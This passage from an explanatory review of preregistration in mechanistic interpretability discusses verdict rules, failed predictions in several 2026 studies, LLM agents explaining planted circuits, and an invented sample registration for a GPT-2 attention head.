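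Several studies allow verdicts other than pass and fail. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) marks one gain of 6.4 points "unclear" because the registered threshold was 8.25, and another result "unscorable" because a sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) stopped one stage before its causal experiment because the model had not performed the task well enough to pass the behavioural screen.

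*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) registered four possible verdicts: corroborated, falsified, inconclusive and undefined. Holonomy here measures how far a small frame turns when carried round a loop in activation space. Richards predicted more of it on planes built from two active sparse-autoencoder features than on planes built from one active and one inactive feature. Richards found clearly less, so the verdict was "falsified". But the rule gives that verdict whenever the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, so an effect in the predicted direction that was too small to matter would have received the same label.

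Failed predictions are common in these studies. Of the fourteen predictions in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Natural Ungrokking* registered seven falsifiers, results that would count against a whole group of predictions, and reports that two occurred. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) attributes three of its most useful results to numerical thresholds, because the researchers could not quietly weaken a claim that had missed its threshold.

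In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) had similarly mixed results with Mamba, a language model design that carries a running state through the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token changes the state, and it opens unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang preregistered a threshold for calling a unit a specialist in these boundaries, along with several predictions.

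- At least three of four other measures would pick out much the same units, with an overlap above 40%. This failed, because the overlaps were between 7% and 15%.
- Two of those measures would be negatively correlated, at below −0.3. This held for heads in the two larger Mamba-2 models but not in the smallest, and failed for individual channels in Mamba-1.
- The gate's values would form two distinct groups in at least half of the cases examined. This held in 87% or more.

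We can't infer from these studies how often registered attributions in general are right. Many of the predictions concern measurements rather than which component produces a behaviour, and researchers who choose to register may differ from those who don't.

### AI agents that state a hypothesis first

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could explain circuits by committing to a hypothesis before each intervention. They used 84 of the networks that Gupta and colleagues had built with planted circuits. These 84 networks contain 163 components with known functions. The agent receives the circuit and must work out what each component does.

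The agent first looks at a component's activity and proposes a hypothesis about what the component does. It then writes a plan that states which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it, writes code to run the test, and gives a verdict. If the hypothesis fails, the agent can try another, up to three in total. If they all fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

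| Model running the agent | Correct label for the component | Correct description of the task | Code ran without error | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

There were five possible labels, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. People rated the test plans on a sample of 17 components.

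The stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but more often made mistakes in testing them. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed to run. One agent suggested that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to alter the component at the spam words, switch off one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the component mattered but not that it combined information from earlier words, so the agent could have confirmed its hypothesis without testing the main claim.

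Without the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without requiring these steps. It described the tasks as accurately as the structured agent using the same model, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. An agent can therefore guess what a circuit does from a few examples, so a correct description is weak evidence that the agent tested anything.

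Results on planted circuits also did not reliably predict results on a naturally trained model. On a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best task descriptions on the planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a component whose activity only correlated with the answer for one that helped produce it. Developers have since released stronger models, so these failure rates may be out of date.

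This procedure is less strict than pre-registration because the agent examines a component before forming a hypothesis and can revise the hypothesis after a failed test. Each revision increases the chance that a false hypothesis will pass. Developers could reduce this risk by recording every attempt and reserving unseen inputs for a final test.

### An example registration

The invented registration below covers one claim about one head in GPT-2 small.

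| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Head 9 in layer 9 helps the model choose the name that appears once, by writing directly to the output. |
| History | The head comes from the circuit published in 2022. The analyst has tried six versions of this test on 200 sentences, which the final test will not reuse. |
| Behaviour | The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name, averaged over all sentences. |
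| Inputs | There will be 1,000 new sentences, half for each order of the names. A public random number, drawn after registration, will select the words. |
| Unit | The unit is the head's output at the last token, just before the model adds it to the running total. |
| Intervention | The analyst replaces this output with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names, and holds all later heads and MLPs at their normal values. |
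| Threshold | The whole 95% confidence interval for the drop must lie above 10% of the intact model's score. |
| Null comparison | The analyst runs the same test on the other 143 heads. The named head's drop must be larger than at least 136 of theirs. |
| Validity checks | The intact model must prefer the right name in at least 95% of sentences, and the same code must detect a planted head in a test network. If either check fails, there is no verdict. |
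| Credit withdrawn | The whole interval lies below 10%, which includes any rise in the score, or the head fails the null comparison. |
| Undecided | The interval includes 10% and the head passes the null comparison. The analyst will not add sentences to settle it. |

Several entries in the registration guard against known mistakes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that code which intervenes at the wrong point in a head can ablate the wrong quantity, so the registration specifies exactly where to intervene. The same paper notes that accuracy is a coarse measure near its ceiling, and GPT-2 small gets over 99% of these sentences right. The planted head follows a rule in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) that if a method can't detect something known to be present, its failure to find an effect elsewhere is not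 evidence of absence.

The analyst also needs to check that 1,000 sentences are enough. If the intact score is about 3.5 and the drop varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 1.0, the interval will extend about 0.06, or just under two percentage points, either side of the average. A head with a true drop of 15% would almost certainly meet the threshold, and one with a true drop of 5% would almost certainly lose its credit. The test would often be inconclusive for true drops between about 8% and 12%.

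The claim is deliberately limited to the head's direct contribution. Backup heads can't hide that contribution because the analyst holds later parts fixed, but the test doesn't show how much the model's performance would drop if someone removed the head and let the others compensate. It also doesn't show whether training produced the effect, which would require testing copies of the network with random weights. Each of these questions would need a separate entry with its own threshold.

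### What freezing cannot fix

The 10% threshold in this example would still need a justification, because registering it doesn't show that a head just above 10% is responsible for the behaviour and one just below is not.

Jiang and Zhang's registered threshold for specialists found heads that mattered, but it did not show that they were the only ones. In the largest Mamba-2 model, ablating the specialist heads did far more damage to predictions at the start of a text than ablating random heads. Jiang and Zhang then chose another set by a different rule, and ablating it did at least as much damage, although it shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first. The first result alone would therefore not have justified calling the specialist heads the circuit for that behaviour.

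Freezing an analysis also doesn't ensure that it measures what the researcher intended. After getting the main result, Richards checked the holonomy measurement further and found that distortion in how the method carries the frame round the loop might explain the difference. The registered prediction still failed, but why it failed is still unclear.

Later researchers can also reverse a registered verdict by testing more widely. If Wang and colleagues had registered their faithfulness test in 2022, with their own templates and a maximum difference of 0.5, the circuit would have passed. Nainani and colleagues would still have found that it fails on sentences that repeat Mary's name. The verdict would have remained correct for the original templates, but not for the behaviour in general.

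Mahale plans to repeat the grid study on Pythia-160m, with 924 runs of the circuit search, and has already specified which results would count as replicating the original conclusions and which as refuting them.
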